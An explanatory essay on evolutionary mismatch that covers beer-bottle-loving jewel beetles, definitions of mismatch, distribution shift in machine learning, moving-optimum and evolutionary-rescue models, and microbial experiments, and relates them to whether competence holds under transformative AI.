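# Evolutionary mismatch: whether competence selected in the past holds in new conditions

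## What evolutionary mismatch is and what would count as evidence for it

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped its bearers in past conditions helps them less, or harms them, in present ones. Biologists and medical researchers use the idea to explain why organisms that natural selection has adapted to their surroundings can do badly when those surroundings change. The idea applies more loosely to anything shaped by trial and elimination, such as a firm that has survived in its market or a machine-learning model fitted to its training data. It is also relevant to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society and the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The people, institutions and AI systems that would have to cope with such a change would all have developed their skills in the conditions before it.

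A small observation from Western Australia shows the mechanism. In September 1981, near Dongara, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles clinging to discarded beer bottles and trying to mate with them. Males of this species, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females, as Crew recounts in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*. Gwynne and Rentz set out four of the squat brown bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted them in all. None let go until removed, and one held on while ants bit into its exposed genitals, according to passages of their paper reproduced in WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013). The bottles were long dry, so the beer was not the attraction, and the males ignored bottles of other shades. In *Beetles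 on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that the males were attracted by the colour of the glass together with the light reflected from small bumps on it, which resembles the reflection from a female's pitted wing cases.

Selection is any process that keeps some variants and discards others by how well they did. Male beetles that flew to large, brown, glinting, dimpled objects left offspring, because nearly every such object in that landscape was a female until people threw bottles out of cars. A human observer would say the purpose of the behaviour was reproduction, but selection produced a response to a cue that used to go along with reproduction. Bottles made that cue unreliable without any change in the beetle. This may have happened again in 2015, when rangers in Kalbarri National Park saw dozens of male jewel beetles trying to mate with safety vests, traffic cones and vehicle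 indicators in fluorescent orange. Nobody had yet tested what drew them when Mitchell (2016) reported the sightings in *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles*.

The harm the bottles did to the species is much less clear than the behaviour itself. WGBH reports a discernible effect on the population and says brewers removed the bumps to protect the beetles. Mitchell reports that motive only as a rumour, and adds that observers saw no threat to the species' survival, because so much of the bush had no bottles. The case is therefore good evidence that a cue can misfire, but poor evidence that this endangers a population.

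### The terms, and the quarrel over "mismatch"

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its bearers' ancestors survive and reproduce. Selected competence is the ability to act well that exists because it worked in the conditions under which selection took place. This notion is broader and also applies to firms and models. An evolutionary trap is a mismatch in which a formerly reliable cue now leads an organism to choose a worse option when a better one is available. The beetles were in such a trap, because there were also real females to choose. Adaptive lag is the distance between a population's average trait and the trait that would now be best, and any population in a changing environment is likely to have some.

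The use of these terms has changed over time. According to Bourrat and Griffiths's *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, the biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in 1942 of "evolutionary traps" for extreme cases in which organisms could not adapt to changed conditions at all, and "mismatch" was first used for adaptive lag in a 1988 medical paper.

Any claim of mismatch is a comparison. Bourrat and Griffiths list what it needs: a biological unit (a gene, say, or an organism), the environment it is in, a reference environment, and a measure of how well it does. If W is the measure, P the trait, E₀ the reference environment and E₁ the actual one, there is a mismatch when

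W(P, E₀) > W(P, E₁).

The disagreement is mostly about what to use for E₀ and whether W should be fitness, roughly the expected number of offspring of an individual with the trait.

In evolutionary medicine, E₀ is usually the past environment that shaped the trait. A 2011 white paper by Lloyd, Wilson and Sober used this approach, defining mismatch as a negative consequence of putting a trait that evolved in one environment into another. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) note in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* that the white paper set off much of the philosophical debate. One objection is that no species has a single ancestral environment. Bourrat and Griffiths answer that E₀ is a set of values in a model of selection, a weighted average over the environments that the population passed through, so it need not be a place or a date. Those values are often hard to determine, but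 sometimes they are easy, as with the gut worms that humans carried more or less constantly until rich countries got rid of them.

Cofnas, whose account Bourrat and Griffiths criticise at length, drops the reference to harm. He defines mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect for which selection favoured it. A mouse's mechanisms for escaping cats are therefore mismatched in a house without cats, even though the mouse is better off there. This definition is attractive because it allows novelty to be good or bad. However, calling a trait mismatched then no longer explains why anything goes wrong. An animal thriving on a single new food that happened to be a perfect diet would count as badly mismatched, because its mechanisms for balancing foods would have nothing to do.

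Morris (2018), in *Stranger in a strange land*, defines E₀ in a third way, as the best possible environment for the organism, whatever its history. Mismatch is then any fitness below the maximum, so nearly every organism is mismatched, including rainforest trees on the nitrogen-poor soils with which they evolved. Morris accepts this consequence, but Bourrat and Griffiths have the stronger argument for any inquiry into causes, because mismatch defined as reduced fitness cannot also explain why fitness is reduced.

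The historical definition is therefore the useful one here, but it is relative. A trait can do worse than it once did and still do well enough. People who worry about competence under new conditions usually mean that W(P, E₁) falls below what survival, or safety, requires, which is a stronger claim than W(P, E₀) > W(P, E₁).

Mismatch has to be measured by expected success over the range of conditions a population meets, because what happens to one animal depends partly on luck. If a tree falls on one of two identical animals, that doesn't make the dead one mismatched. Mistakes can also happen when conditions haven't changed. A water flea that grows armour after detecting a predator's chemical traces wastes resources if it then lives in a pool without predators. Its rule may still be the best available, because even the best rule for acting on imperfect cues sometimes fails. A single male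 beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle could be making a similar error. Gwynne told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that mating errors by males are common among animals, the theory being that sperm takes few resources to produce and an occasional mistake does a male little harm. Evidence of mismatch would be a higher rate of harmful errors in the new conditions than in the old.

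### Three speeds of adjustment

An organism or institution can come to fit its conditions in several ways, and selection is the slowest because it acts across generations. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a training run, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its score on the training data. A new run on new data can produce a model that fits new conditions.

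Change within a lifetime is faster. Biologists use the term plasticity for changes in an individual's traits or behaviour that respond to its surroundings and involve no genetic change. Learning is one form. A deployed AI model can show in-context learning, which means it gets better at a task by using information in its input while its weights stay the same. Some systems also use test-time training, which updates the weights during use by training on the current case or stream of cases.

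Someone who sees the problem can also deliberately redesign the agent or its surroundings. Farmers in the American Midwest once put red insulators on electric fences, and hummingbirds died when they probed them as if they were flowers. According to WGBH, the manufacturer stopped using red paint when it learned of this. The fix did not require the birds to evolve or learn anything. For AI systems, redesign includes giving a model new tools or forbidding a use it is unfit for, and for institutions it includes new rules. Redesign is the only one of the three responses that can be based on a forecast, before the new conditions have done any damage.

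Organisms can adapt in ways faster than genetic evolution, such as learning, and this changes what counts as mismatch. Under one definition from nutrition research, which Bourrat and Griffiths adopt, mismatch occurs when environmental change exceeds the *combined* capacity of an organism's modes of adaptation. An organism whose genes were selected in a different environment is therefore mismatched only if it remains poorly adapted even with learning and its other modes of adaptation.

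The capacity to learn, however, is itself a product of past selection, and it relies on cues. Infants form tastes partly from flavours in their mother's milk, which used to be a fair guide to the foods around them. Formula breaks that connection, and a child who learns from it as selection favoured may learn to avoid the taste of vegetables. Bourrat and Griffiths call this an evolutionary developmental mismatch, in which the mechanism of adjustment itself no longer fits. Deliberate redesign has a similar weakness, since it depends on the competence of the designers. People also create many of the novelties they then have to adjust to. Bourrat and Griffiths cite the behavioural ecologists Laland and Brown's hypothesis that humans have, on balance, reduced their own adaptive lag by remaking their environment. They note that the theory also allows for a population to lower its own fitness by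 changing its surroundings.

### Distribution shift

The machine-learning counterpart of a changed environment is distribution shift, a difference between the data or situations a model was trained on and those it handles in use. Training lowers the model's average error over examples drawn from some distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and right answers y. It does not directly control the error on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

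The shift can take two forms. The mix of inputs can change while the right answer to each stays the same. For example, a model that screens card payments for fraud may start to receive payments from a country that hardly appeared in its training data. Or the relation between inputs and right answers can change, as when fraudsters abandon the purchase pattern that the model relied on to detect them. The beetles' case was closer to the second. Males still saw the glint of brown dimples, but it was less likely to come from a female. Researchers call inputs or tasks out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from those in training. This can be hard to establish for large language models, because pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, uses very large and varied data.

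A shift corresponds to the change from E₀ to E₁, and it produces a mismatch only if performance falls as a result. AI researchers can measure both sides of the inequality by running the same frozen model on old and new data, whereas biologists often have to reconstruct an ancestral environment that no longer exists. But a lower score on the new data may only mean that the data are harder for any model, so a fair test also needs a comparison with a model trained on the new conditions.

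### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

In new conditions, a competent agent may no longer achieve its aim, which is failed competence. It may also show misdirected competence, where it achieves its aim as skilfully as before but the aim no longer serves the purpose it once did.

Animal feeding gives a clear example of each. Bourrat and Griffiths describe animals that regulate what they eat towards a target mix of nutrients. An animal that lives on fruit and leaves cannot reach its target in the season without fruit, because leaves alone contain too much protein. That is a failure to hit the target. Another animal, perhaps a human, eats until it has had a fixed amount of protein. When protein supplies 14% of the energy in its food, it takes in 86/14, or about 6.1, units of energy from fat and carbohydrate for each unit from protein. When the share falls to 12.5%, it takes in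 87.5/12.5, or 7. A drop of 1.5 percentage points in protein therefore raises its intake of fat and carbohydrate by 14%, and the animal gets fat because it hits its protein target exactly. Whether this accounts for much human obesity is unsettled, and Bourrat and Griffiths offer it only as an illustration.

This distinction is not always clear. Whether the beetles failed to mate or succeeded in mounting brown dimpled objects depends on how one describes their aim, and beetles have no stated aim. Firms and AI systems usually have a recorded target, such as a profit figure or a training objective, so the question is easier to ask. The distinction matters because more skill tends to help an agent that is failing at the right task but makes matters worse when the agent is succeeding at the wrong one.

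### The argument about transformative AI

The pessimistic case can now be set out in steps.

1. Selection shaped the competence of people, institutions and AI systems in past conditions.
2. The conditions of transformative AI differ from those in ways that matter to that competence.
3. Selection cannot follow in the time available.
4. No faster route of adjustment makes up the difference.
5. So competence fails.

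Every step must concern the same competence. Evidence that human diets have not adapted to supermarkets, and that AI changes office work, does not show that office workers will lose their judgement. "Fails" in the last line must also mean that the competence falls below what is adequate, so evidence of some decline is not enough.

Premise 1 requires historical evidence. Laboratory evolution supplies the best, because the experimenter sets the conditions and records what happens. Good evidence is harder to get for firms, since a company may have survived by luck, in which case it was less competent than its record suggests. Even when Premise 1 is true, competence may carry over to new conditions if past conditions varied a good deal, because selection may then have favoured flexible habits.

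That makes premise 2 more demanding than it looks. New conditions always differ in some respect, but what matters is whether the difference affects something the competence relies on. Evidence on this comes from observations of wild species in altered habitats, comparisons of human populations in old and new conditions (including tests for mismatch in human disease), and, most directly, tests of trained models on unfamiliar data. None of it comes from observing transformative AI itself, so part of premise 2 will remain a forecast, possibly under Knightian uncertainty, where we can't assign probabilities because we don't know all the possible outcomes.

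Premise 3 concerns how fast conditions change compared with how fast adaptation occurs. Mathematical models can estimate how fast an environment may change before a population falls too far behind, and experiments on laboratory populations can test those estimates. Some declining populations do adapt genetically in time to escape extinction, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. For markets, the evidence is how quickly better-suited firms replace failing ones, and for AI, it is how quickly developers can retrain their systems. The unit of analysis matters a great deal because an industry can recover its competence even as most of its firms fail, which may not reassure someone asking whether institutions will cope.

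Premise 4 is the most important and the hardest to establish, because it claims that no faster route is adequate, and a single adequate route would refute it. Relevant evidence includes plasticity in wild animals, the record of established firms that tried to learn new ways of working, and experiments on AI systems that adapt during use. Evidence from something like the feared conditions includes incidents in which institutions working at human speed met systems working at machine speed, and the performance of AI systems outside the settings in which their developers tested them. Such cases are realistic but hard to interpret. When an institution mishandles a fast-moving event, it may have lacked time to adjust, or it may never have been competent at that kind of task, in which case premise 1 fails and the case is not a mismatch.

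An agent can adjust quickly and keep all its skill, yet still pursue a target that is no longer worth pursuing, so misdirected competence needs a separate argument. Testing for it requires measuring how well the agent achieves its own target and, separately, how well that target still matches what people wanted from the agent.

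## Mathematical models of selection in a changing environment

The moving-optimum model is biologists' standard tool for studying whether selection can keep up with a changing environment. Lynch and Lande set it out in 1993, and Bürger and Lynch developed it further in 1995. In the model, a population has one measurable trait, such as the date a bird lays its eggs, and the best value of that trait shifts a little every generation. The model gives a critical rate of change, above which the population dies out even though it keeps evolving in the right direction.

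### A best value that moves steadily

Let z be an individual's trait value and θ the best value. Fitness falls off on either side of θ along a bell curve:

W(z) = W₀ exp(−(z − θ)² / 2ω²).

If the width ω is large, individuals far from the best value still do fairly well, so selection is weak.

Trait values in the population follow a normal distribution with mean m. Their variance has two parts: a genetic part g, which offspring inherit, and a part e that comes from accidents of growth and surroundings, which they don't. Averaging W over everyone gives the population's growth factor, the number of individuals in the next generation for each one in this:

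growth factor = R exp(−L² / 2(g + V)).

Here L = θ − m is the adaptive lag, V = ω² + e measures the weakness of selection, and R is the growth factor at zero lag. R is slightly below W₀ because most individuals differ slightly from the best value even when the average matches it.

The next step is to find how far the mean moves in one generation. By an equation of Lande's, it moves by g times the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. That slope is L/(g + V), so

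change in m = L × g/(g + V).

Selection therefore closes a fixed fraction, g/(g + V), of whatever lag there is. Meanwhile the best value moves on by k, and the new lag is

L′ = L − L × g/(g + V) + k.

A well-adapted population starts with no lag and so barely responds at first. As the gap widens, the same fraction amounts to a larger step, until the population closes exactly k each generation and the lag stops growing. Setting L′ = L gives its final size:

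L = k(g + V)/g.

*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* restates Lynch and Lande's own version, which treats time as continuous and gives kV/g. The two versions give almost the same result when V is much larger than g.

From then on the population moves exactly as fast as the best value does, but always behind it. It survives if its growth factor at that distance is at least 1. Setting the growth factor to 1 and solving for k gives the critical rate:

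k_c = g √(2 ln R / (g + V)).

As an example, suppose the trait is measured in units of its standard deviation, so that g + e = 1, with g = 0.3, V = 20 and R = 2. Each generation the population closes 0.3/20.3 of its lag, or about 1.5%. If the best value moves by k = 0.02 per generation, the lag settles at about 1.35 standard deviations and the growth factor is 1.91, only slightly lower than at zero lag. If k = 0.10, the lag heads toward about 6.8, where the growth factor is 0.65 and the population loses about a third of its members every generation. The limit is k_c = 0.078, at a lag of 5.3. The logarithm of the growth factor falls with the square of the lag, so making k five times larger makes this drop twenty-five times larger.

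The collapse at k = 0.10 also comes late. Only 1.5% of the gap closes per generation, so the lag takes about 47 generations to get halfway to its final value and about 100 to pass 5.3. For those 100 generations the population can still replace itself, and its average trait moves in the right direction at an increasing speed. An observer would probably call this successful adaptation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, warn against this inference, since biologists seldom know where the best value is and a population that changes steadily may be falling further behind. Biologists can estimate the lag indirectly, because the slope of log fitness equals L/(g + V). They can measure how strongly selection favours, say, birds that lay earlier and calculate the lag from that, as *Adaptive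 responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* does.

### Why weak selection is dangerous

Over much of the model's range, a forgiving environment, where selection is weaker, puts a population at greater risk, contrary to what one would expect. Suppose that g = 0.3, R = 2 and the best value moves at k = 0.05. With V = 20, the lag settles at 3.4 and the growth factor is 1.5. With selection four times weaker, at V = 80, the lag settles at 13.4 and the growth factor is 0.66, so the population dies out.

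Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, trace this to the difference between relative and absolute fitness. Evolution depends on how much better some individuals do than others, while population size depends on how well they do overall. When the fitness curve is flat, differences large enough to drive evolution at the required speed exist only far from the best value, where everyone does badly. The population usually has plenty of genetic variation left when it starts to collapse. Very strong selection is harmful too, because even ordinary variation around the average then lowers fitness, so the critical rate is highest when selection is fairly strong. Kopp and Matuszewski add that populations under weak selection tend to build up more genetic variation (a larger g), which may offset part of the disadvantage of weak selection.

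The model's first simplification is that g is constant. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, genetic variance can rise up to fourfold once the best value starts moving, as formerly rare gene variants become common, but only in populations with an effective size (the number that counts for genetics) above about 5,000. Below 200 or 300, the effect is small. Even in large populations, the increase may come too late if change is fast. The basic model also leaves out random fluctuations around the trend, which lower the critical rate.

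If fitness follows a bell curve, selection towards the best trait value strengthens in proportion to the population's lag behind it, however large the lag gets, so the lag always settles at a steady size. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, describe recent theory in which fitness falls off in other ways. Selection far from the best value may then be too weak for the population to keep up, and once the lag passes that tipping point, it grows without limit.

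Real organisms also have many traits, and genes that affect one often affect others. The relevant g is the genetic variance in the direction in which the best combination of traits is moving. A population may have plenty of genetic variance in every trait but very little in the combination it needs. Shared genes can even move a trait away from its best value when that value has not changed, and keep it away for as long as the other trait is evolving toward its own best value.

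### Estimates of the critical rate

Bürger and Lynch put typical maximum sustainable rates at around 10% of a standard deviation per generation, and speculated that they might be as low as 1%. Eighteen years later, Kopp and Matuszewski judged, as a rule of thumb, that sustainable rates probably do not often exceed 10%. A population can change faster for a while, but its numbers fall. In one drought, the average beak in a population of Darwin's finches grew by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85% of the birds died.

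Pagel and colleagues arrive at a lower figure. They simulated about 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with trait variances, heritabilities and mutation rates drawn from published surveys of real organisms. Each population spent 10,000 generations with a fixed best trait value. The best value then moved at a constant rate until the population died out or had lasted another 240,000 generations. Only 6,158 populations, or 5.1%, lasted that long. Their median rate of change was 3.1% of a standard deviation per generation. But these survivors had about twice the usual supply of new mutations, and adjusting for that lowers the median to 1.9%. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain no more than about 2 to 4%.

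The 5.1% figure depends heavily on the speeds that the simulation imposed, so it does not estimate the share of species that can cope with a changing climate. Pagel and colleagues chose these speeds evenly between 0 and 0.3, in units in which a typical trait had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3. Roughly half of the populations therefore had to follow a target moving by half a standard deviation or more per generation, far above anyone's estimate of the limit. The sustainable rate among the survivors is more informative.

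The simulation also made survival easier by refilling every population to 1,000 after each round of deaths, so a population died out only if all its members died in one generation. The median population lasted 141 generations. Few animal populations seem to recover after losing half their members in one generation, and if one counts such populations as lost, the median falls to 47.

Pagel and colleagues check the simulations against theory with a formula for the critical rate:

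k_c ≈ g/(g + V) × √((g + V) ln[N₀ω/√(g + V)]),

where N₀ is the number of offspring per surviving parent. The expression in square brackets is R written out in full, so this is the formula derived above, except that the 2 under the root is missing. It may be only a misprint. Applied to the worked example, their version gives 0.055 instead of 0.078. For the surviving populations they report a median critical rate of 0.022, which is odd, because those same populations had survived a median rate of 0.031. Multiplying 0.022 by √2 gives 0.031. An omitted 2 would therefore explain the gap, although so might the rise in genetic variance under directional change, which the formula ignores. Either way, the result stays inside their range of 2 to 4%.

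Their comparison with field data supports the range less than it first appears to. They took 37 wild populations, nearly all birds, that other researchers had followed for a median of 29 years. In 25 of them, breeding, migration or a similar event was getting earlier, at a median rate of 2.2% of a standard deviation per year. At two to four years per generation, this is 4.4 to 8.8% per generation, above the proposed limit. But change was slower in longer studies, and extending this pattern suggests a long-run rate of 2 to 4% per generation for most birds.

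The match is pleasing, but the rate at which birds have changed may not be the fastest rate at which they could change. It is also unclear whether the birds evolved at all. Pagel and colleagues themselves quote a review by Charmantier that found no direct evidence that birds have responded genetically to current climate change in the timing of their lives. Great tits, for example, have laid steadily earlier over a 60-year study, and the variation in their laying dates has halved, as one might expect under strong selection. But the researchers who ran the study think plasticity can account for the whole trend.

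Laboratory breeding shows that the limit is mainly demographic. Fruit flies under artificial selection have changed by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 to 90 generations, several times the supposed maximum rate. The experimenters discarded 80 to 95% of each generation and then bred the numbers back up, whereas a wild population would have to recover from such losses without help.

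These rates are per generation, so the time a change takes in years depends on generation length. At 2 to 4%, a change of one standard deviation takes 25 to 50 generations. An insect with several generations a year could change that much within a few decades, but polar bears, whose generations last 11 years, would need 275 to 550 years. Pagel and colleagues suggest that species with generations longer than about three or four years are already at risk of evolving too slowly to keep up with climate change.

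### A single sudden shift

Often conditions change abruptly and then stay changed, as when a factory poisons a river. In 1995 Gomulkiewicz and Holt modelled this case and, according to Chevin and Bridle, coined the term evolutionary rescue. In their model, the trait's best value jumps and the average growth factor drops below 1, so the population shrinks. Meanwhile, selection moves the trait towards the new best value. If the growth factor rises back above 1 before the population dies out, the population recovers, and its size over time follows a U-shaped curve. Researchers have since looked for rescue in yeast, bacteria and a wild monkeyflower.

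The equations already derived still apply, with k = 0 after the jump. The lag shrinks by 1.5% per generation, as in the worked example, and the population declines until the lag is below 5.3 standard deviations. A slightly larger jump causes a much deeper decline. If a population starts with 10,000 individuals, a jump of 6 standard deviations makes it fall for nine generations, to about 4,200, and then recover. After a jump of 7, it falls for 19 generations and reaches a minimum of about 100. After a jump of 8, the calculated minimum is 0.17 of an individual, which means extinction.

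The speed of the change matters just as much. If the target moves the same seven standard deviations at 0.07 standard deviations per generation for 100 generations, the growth factor never drops below 1, because 0.07 is under the critical rate. People who argue for slowing AI development have a similar effect in mind. However, a population that has fallen behind can still catch up after a sudden shift, because the target then stays put, whereas it cannot catch up while the target keeps moving faster than the critical rate.

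Gomulkiewicz and Holt found that rescue is most likely in large populations with plenty of genetic variation and a small initial lag. Their model assumes that crowding has no effect on growth and that genetic variance stays constant while the population crashes. Nordstrom, Hufbauer and colleagues (2023), in *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, dropped both assumptions in simulations that started with 20 or 100 individuals. Competition for resources made extinction more common, most of all in the larger and initially better-adapted populations that were safe in earlier models. In the populations that died out, small numbers let useful gene variants disappear by chance, which slowed adaptation and kept numbers small.

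Crowding can also have the opposite effect. Chevin and Bridle point out that as the old type dies off, it leaves more room for a rare new type that can cope with the new conditions. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on whether rescue comes from many small genetic differences or one mutation of large effect.

### Rescue by a single gene

Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, model adaptation through a single mutation. This is realistic for some kinds of human disturbance, since insects have often become resistant to insecticides, and bacteria to antibiotics, through changes in single genes. Suppose that after the environment changes, ordinary individuals leave on average 1 − r offspring, so the population declines by a fraction r per generation. Carriers of a rare gene variant leave 1 + s − r, with s greater than r, so their numbers can grow.

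The variant can come from two sources. It may already be present at a low frequency p₀ as part of the population's standing variation, the inherited differences that exist when conditions change. Then there are N₀p₀ copies at the start, where N₀ is the size of the population. Or it may arise by new mutation at a rate u per individual per generation. The shrinking population produces N₀u copies in the first generation, slightly fewer in the next, and N₀u/r in all before it disappears. Most copies vanish by bad luck while they are still rare. Each has a chance of about 2(s − r) of escaping this, so the probability that at least one copy saves the population is

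P ≈ 1 − exp[−2N₀(s − r)(p₀ + u/r)].

Take r = 0.01, s = 0.02 and u = 1 in 100,000, values that Orr and Unckless use in one of their simulations. Suppose also that the variant cost its carriers 2% of their fitness before the shift, which would have kept it at a frequency of about p₀ = u/0.02 = 0.0005. The formula then gives these chances of rescue:

| Starting population | By new mutation alone | By standing variation alone | By either |
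|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 63% | 95% |

A population ten times as large has ten times as many chances of rescue, so it would probably survive where the smaller one would probably go extinct. New mutation contributes more than standing variation here because u/r is greater than p₀. If the variant had reduced fitness by only 0.5% in the old conditions, it would have been four times as common at the start, and standing variation alone would have saved the smaller population 33% of the time. Standing variation is therefore more likely to save a population when the variant did little harm before it became useful.

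Standing variation also rescues populations sooner. Orr and Unckless's equations give the average turning point for rescued populations that began with 10,000 members. It comes at about 265 generations, with some 1,400 individuals left, if the variant was present from the start, and at about 300 generations, with around 1,000 left, if the variant had to arise by mutation.

All this assumes that a suitable mutation exists. Wahl and Campos (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, compared models in which every mutation is a new draw from endless possibilities with models in which a population can only draw repeatedly from a fixed list. Averaged over many such lists, rescue was always less likely with a fixed list, because if nothing on the list works, trying it again doesn't help. If the list has five mutations, each with a 10% chance of being useful, the chance that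 at least one is useful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A larger population is more likely to find a rare useful mutation, but even an enormous one that relies on a single mutation cannot have more than a 41% chance of rescue.

### When plasticity buys time

So far only genes have changed. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, added plasticity to the moving-optimum model. Suppose the temperature rises by c degrees per generation and the best trait value shifts by B for each degree. Individuals adjust their own trait by b for each degree. Selection then has to make up only the difference, (B − b)c, so the highest temperature rise per generation that the population can survive is

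c_max = k_c / |B − b|.

With k_c = 0.078 from the worked example and B = 1, a population without plasticity can withstand a rise of up to 0.078 degrees per generation. This limit doubles if b = 0.5 and is ten times as high if b = 0.9. At b = 1 there is no limit, because every individual adjusts perfectly. At b = 1.5 individuals overshoot by as much as they undershoot at b = 0.5, so the limit is the same. At b = −0.5 they adjust in the wrong direction, and the limit drops to 0.052, lower than it would be without plasticity.

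Plasticity moves the phenotype part of the way toward the new optimum, which weakens selection and slows genetic change. In this model, the benefit of plasticity outweighs the slower genetic change. But plasticity may also lower the growth factor at zero lag, for instance because of the senses and machinery it needs. If this reduction is large enough, a population can survive the fastest environmental change when its plasticity is moderate.

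The formula's weakness is its extreme sensitivity as b approaches B, because biologists seldom know either slope well. Pagel and colleagues cite a prediction that great tits could keep up with warming of almost 0.5°C per year, about 25 times the current rate. Without plasticity, the same model gives 0.028°C per year, only slightly above the current 0.02. Nearly all of the apparent safety therefore depends on b and B staying the same at temperatures great tits have not yet experienced.

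Kopp and Matuszewski recount how Gienapp and colleagues applied both kinds of model to a Dutch population of great tits. Bürger and Lynch's model put the population close to its limit even under mild climate change, whereas the model with plasticity implied that faster warming would make survival easier. Gienapp and colleagues considered the second result an artefact of using average spring temperature as a proxy for whatever determines the best laying date. The faster the warming, the weaker the correlation between the two, much as an animal's cue can become less reliable when its environment changes.

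For the animal, an unreliable cue can turn plasticity into a liability. A small calculation shows how. Let the best trait value vary from year to year with variance 1, and let the animal respond with strength b to a cue that also has variance 1 and has a correlation ρ with the best value. Its average squared error is

1 + b² − 2bρ.

Ignoring the cue (b = 0) gives an error of 1. The best response is b = ρ, where the strength of the response equals the reliability of the cue. An animal that evolved with a cue of reliability 0.9 will have b = 0.9 and an error of 0.19. If reliability then falls to 0.4 but b stays the same, the error is 1.09, so the animal would do better to ignore the cue. Chevin and Bridle report the same result from full population models, in which plasticity that does not match the predictability of the environment raises the risk of extinction.

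Plasticity is partly heritable, so selection can change it. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a model of Lande's in which a sudden shift first favours the individuals that respond most strongly to their surroundings. The population quickly gets near the new best trait value by becoming more plastic. Only later does genetic change replace the plastic response, and plasticity then declines. Chevin and Lande added population size to this model and found that evolving plasticity made rescue much more likely.

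Kopp and Matuszewski expect species from variable environments to cope better with new changes than species from very stable ones, because they are more likely to have evolved plasticity and a stock of genetic variation. They mention tropical cold-blooded animals, which are adapted to a narrow range of temperatures, as a group at particular risk. However, plasticity that evolved in a variable environment helps only while the cues it depends on remain reliable.

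### Changes without a known target

Every model described here assumes that a trait has a best value, that the population already varies in that trait, and that the population would do well enough if it reached that value. Many environmental changes fit these assumptions. For example, a bird that needs to lay eggs a week earlier already has neighbours that lay a few days earlier than it does.

The first assumption that can fail is that a population with the best trait value can sustain itself. Chevin and Bridle distinguish soft limits, set by how fast existing gene variants can spread, from hard limits, which only an innovation in body or behaviour can overcome. In the equations, a hard limit lowers the peak of the bell curve. If R at the peak falls below 1, the population shrinks even at zero lag, and faster evolution along the old scale cannot stop the decline. Chevin and Bridle restrict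 their review to soft limits and leave such innovations to a separate article.

The new conditions may also demand an ability that was never under selection. Pagel and colleagues mention that the loss of sea ice requires polar bears to swim long distances without rest. If the population has no inherited variation in the ability it needs, g = 0 in that direction, the critical rate is zero, and the lag grows by k every generation. How often populations lack such variation is uncertain. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a review by Kirkpatrick, which found that genetic variation tends to lie along far fewer dimensions than the number of traits biologists measure. They also cite work by Agrawal and Stinchcombe, who found that links between traits sometimes slow adaptation, sometimes speed it up, and often make little difference.

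The simple models also assume that the best value moves independently of the population. When rivals adapt too, they cause part of that movement. Kopp and Matuszewski describe models in which a competitor blocks a species from evolving towards its new best value, and others in which the competitor pushes the species towards it. For firms in a market, or for institutions that have to deal with AI systems, it is probably normal for the best value to shift in response to their own adaptation.

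Even setting g = 0 requires knowing which trait is missing. If a change creates new kinds of problems, researchers may not be able to predict which abilities will matter, and then they have no trait to measure, no standard deviation to measure it in and no value for k. They can use a critical rate of 2 to 4% per generation to show that the climate is warming too fast for a given bird, but they cannot compare that rate with the speed of a change whose direction is unknown.

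## Laboratory experiments on populations under sudden and gradual change

Extinction depends partly on chance, so estimating how likely a population is to survive a change requires many copies of that population. This is one reason evolutionary rescue is hard to prove in the wild. Chevin and Bridle give two others: researchers must follow a population for many generations, and they can't control its environment, so a recovery may only mean the stress has eased. Experiments on microbes avoid all three problems. Yeast reproduces within hours, a robot can maintain thousands of populations, and the experimenter decides how much salt or antibiotic each one gets, and when.

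### Survival after a sudden shock

In 2009 Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez exposed hundreds of populations of baker's yeast to a salt concentration that normally kills it. They varied the size of the populations and estimated how often resistant cells occurred in them beforehand. Populations above a clear threshold size could recover, sometimes within 25 generations. According to Bell's 2017 review of the field, *Evolutionary Rescue*, rescue became more frequent as population size increased, much as theory predicts.

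As in Orr and Unckless's model, a larger population is more likely to contain resistant cells when the shock comes, and diversity helps for the same reason. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer and colleagues exposed hundreds of populations of a soil bacterium to streptomycin. Populations mixed from several clones became resistant more often than those from a single clone. Bell describes a similar result in flour beetles switched from wheat to corn. Populations from a single strain died out, but mixed ones often declined and then recovered. He also grew green algae in the dark, where only those able to feed on acetate could live. Asexual lines almost always died out, whereas most populations from sexual crosses survived, so sex may have brought together gene variants that no single line had.

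### The same dose at different speeds

Lindsey and colleagues (2013) tested how the speed of a dose increase affects survival, using the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the antibiotic rifampicin. They gave 801 populations the full dose in one step, raised the dose at a moderate rate for 270, and raised it gradually for 184. Very few populations survived the sudden increase, most survived the gradual one, and the survival rate for the moderate increase was in between.

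The slowly treated bacteria had more time, and they also became resistant in a different way. Rifampicin attacks the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. The few survivors of the sudden dose each had a single mutation in a gene for this enzyme. After a gradual increase, resistant bacteria usually had two or more mutations. The first had spread because it protected them against a low dose. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013), a press release on the experiment, compares these mutations to a relay team.

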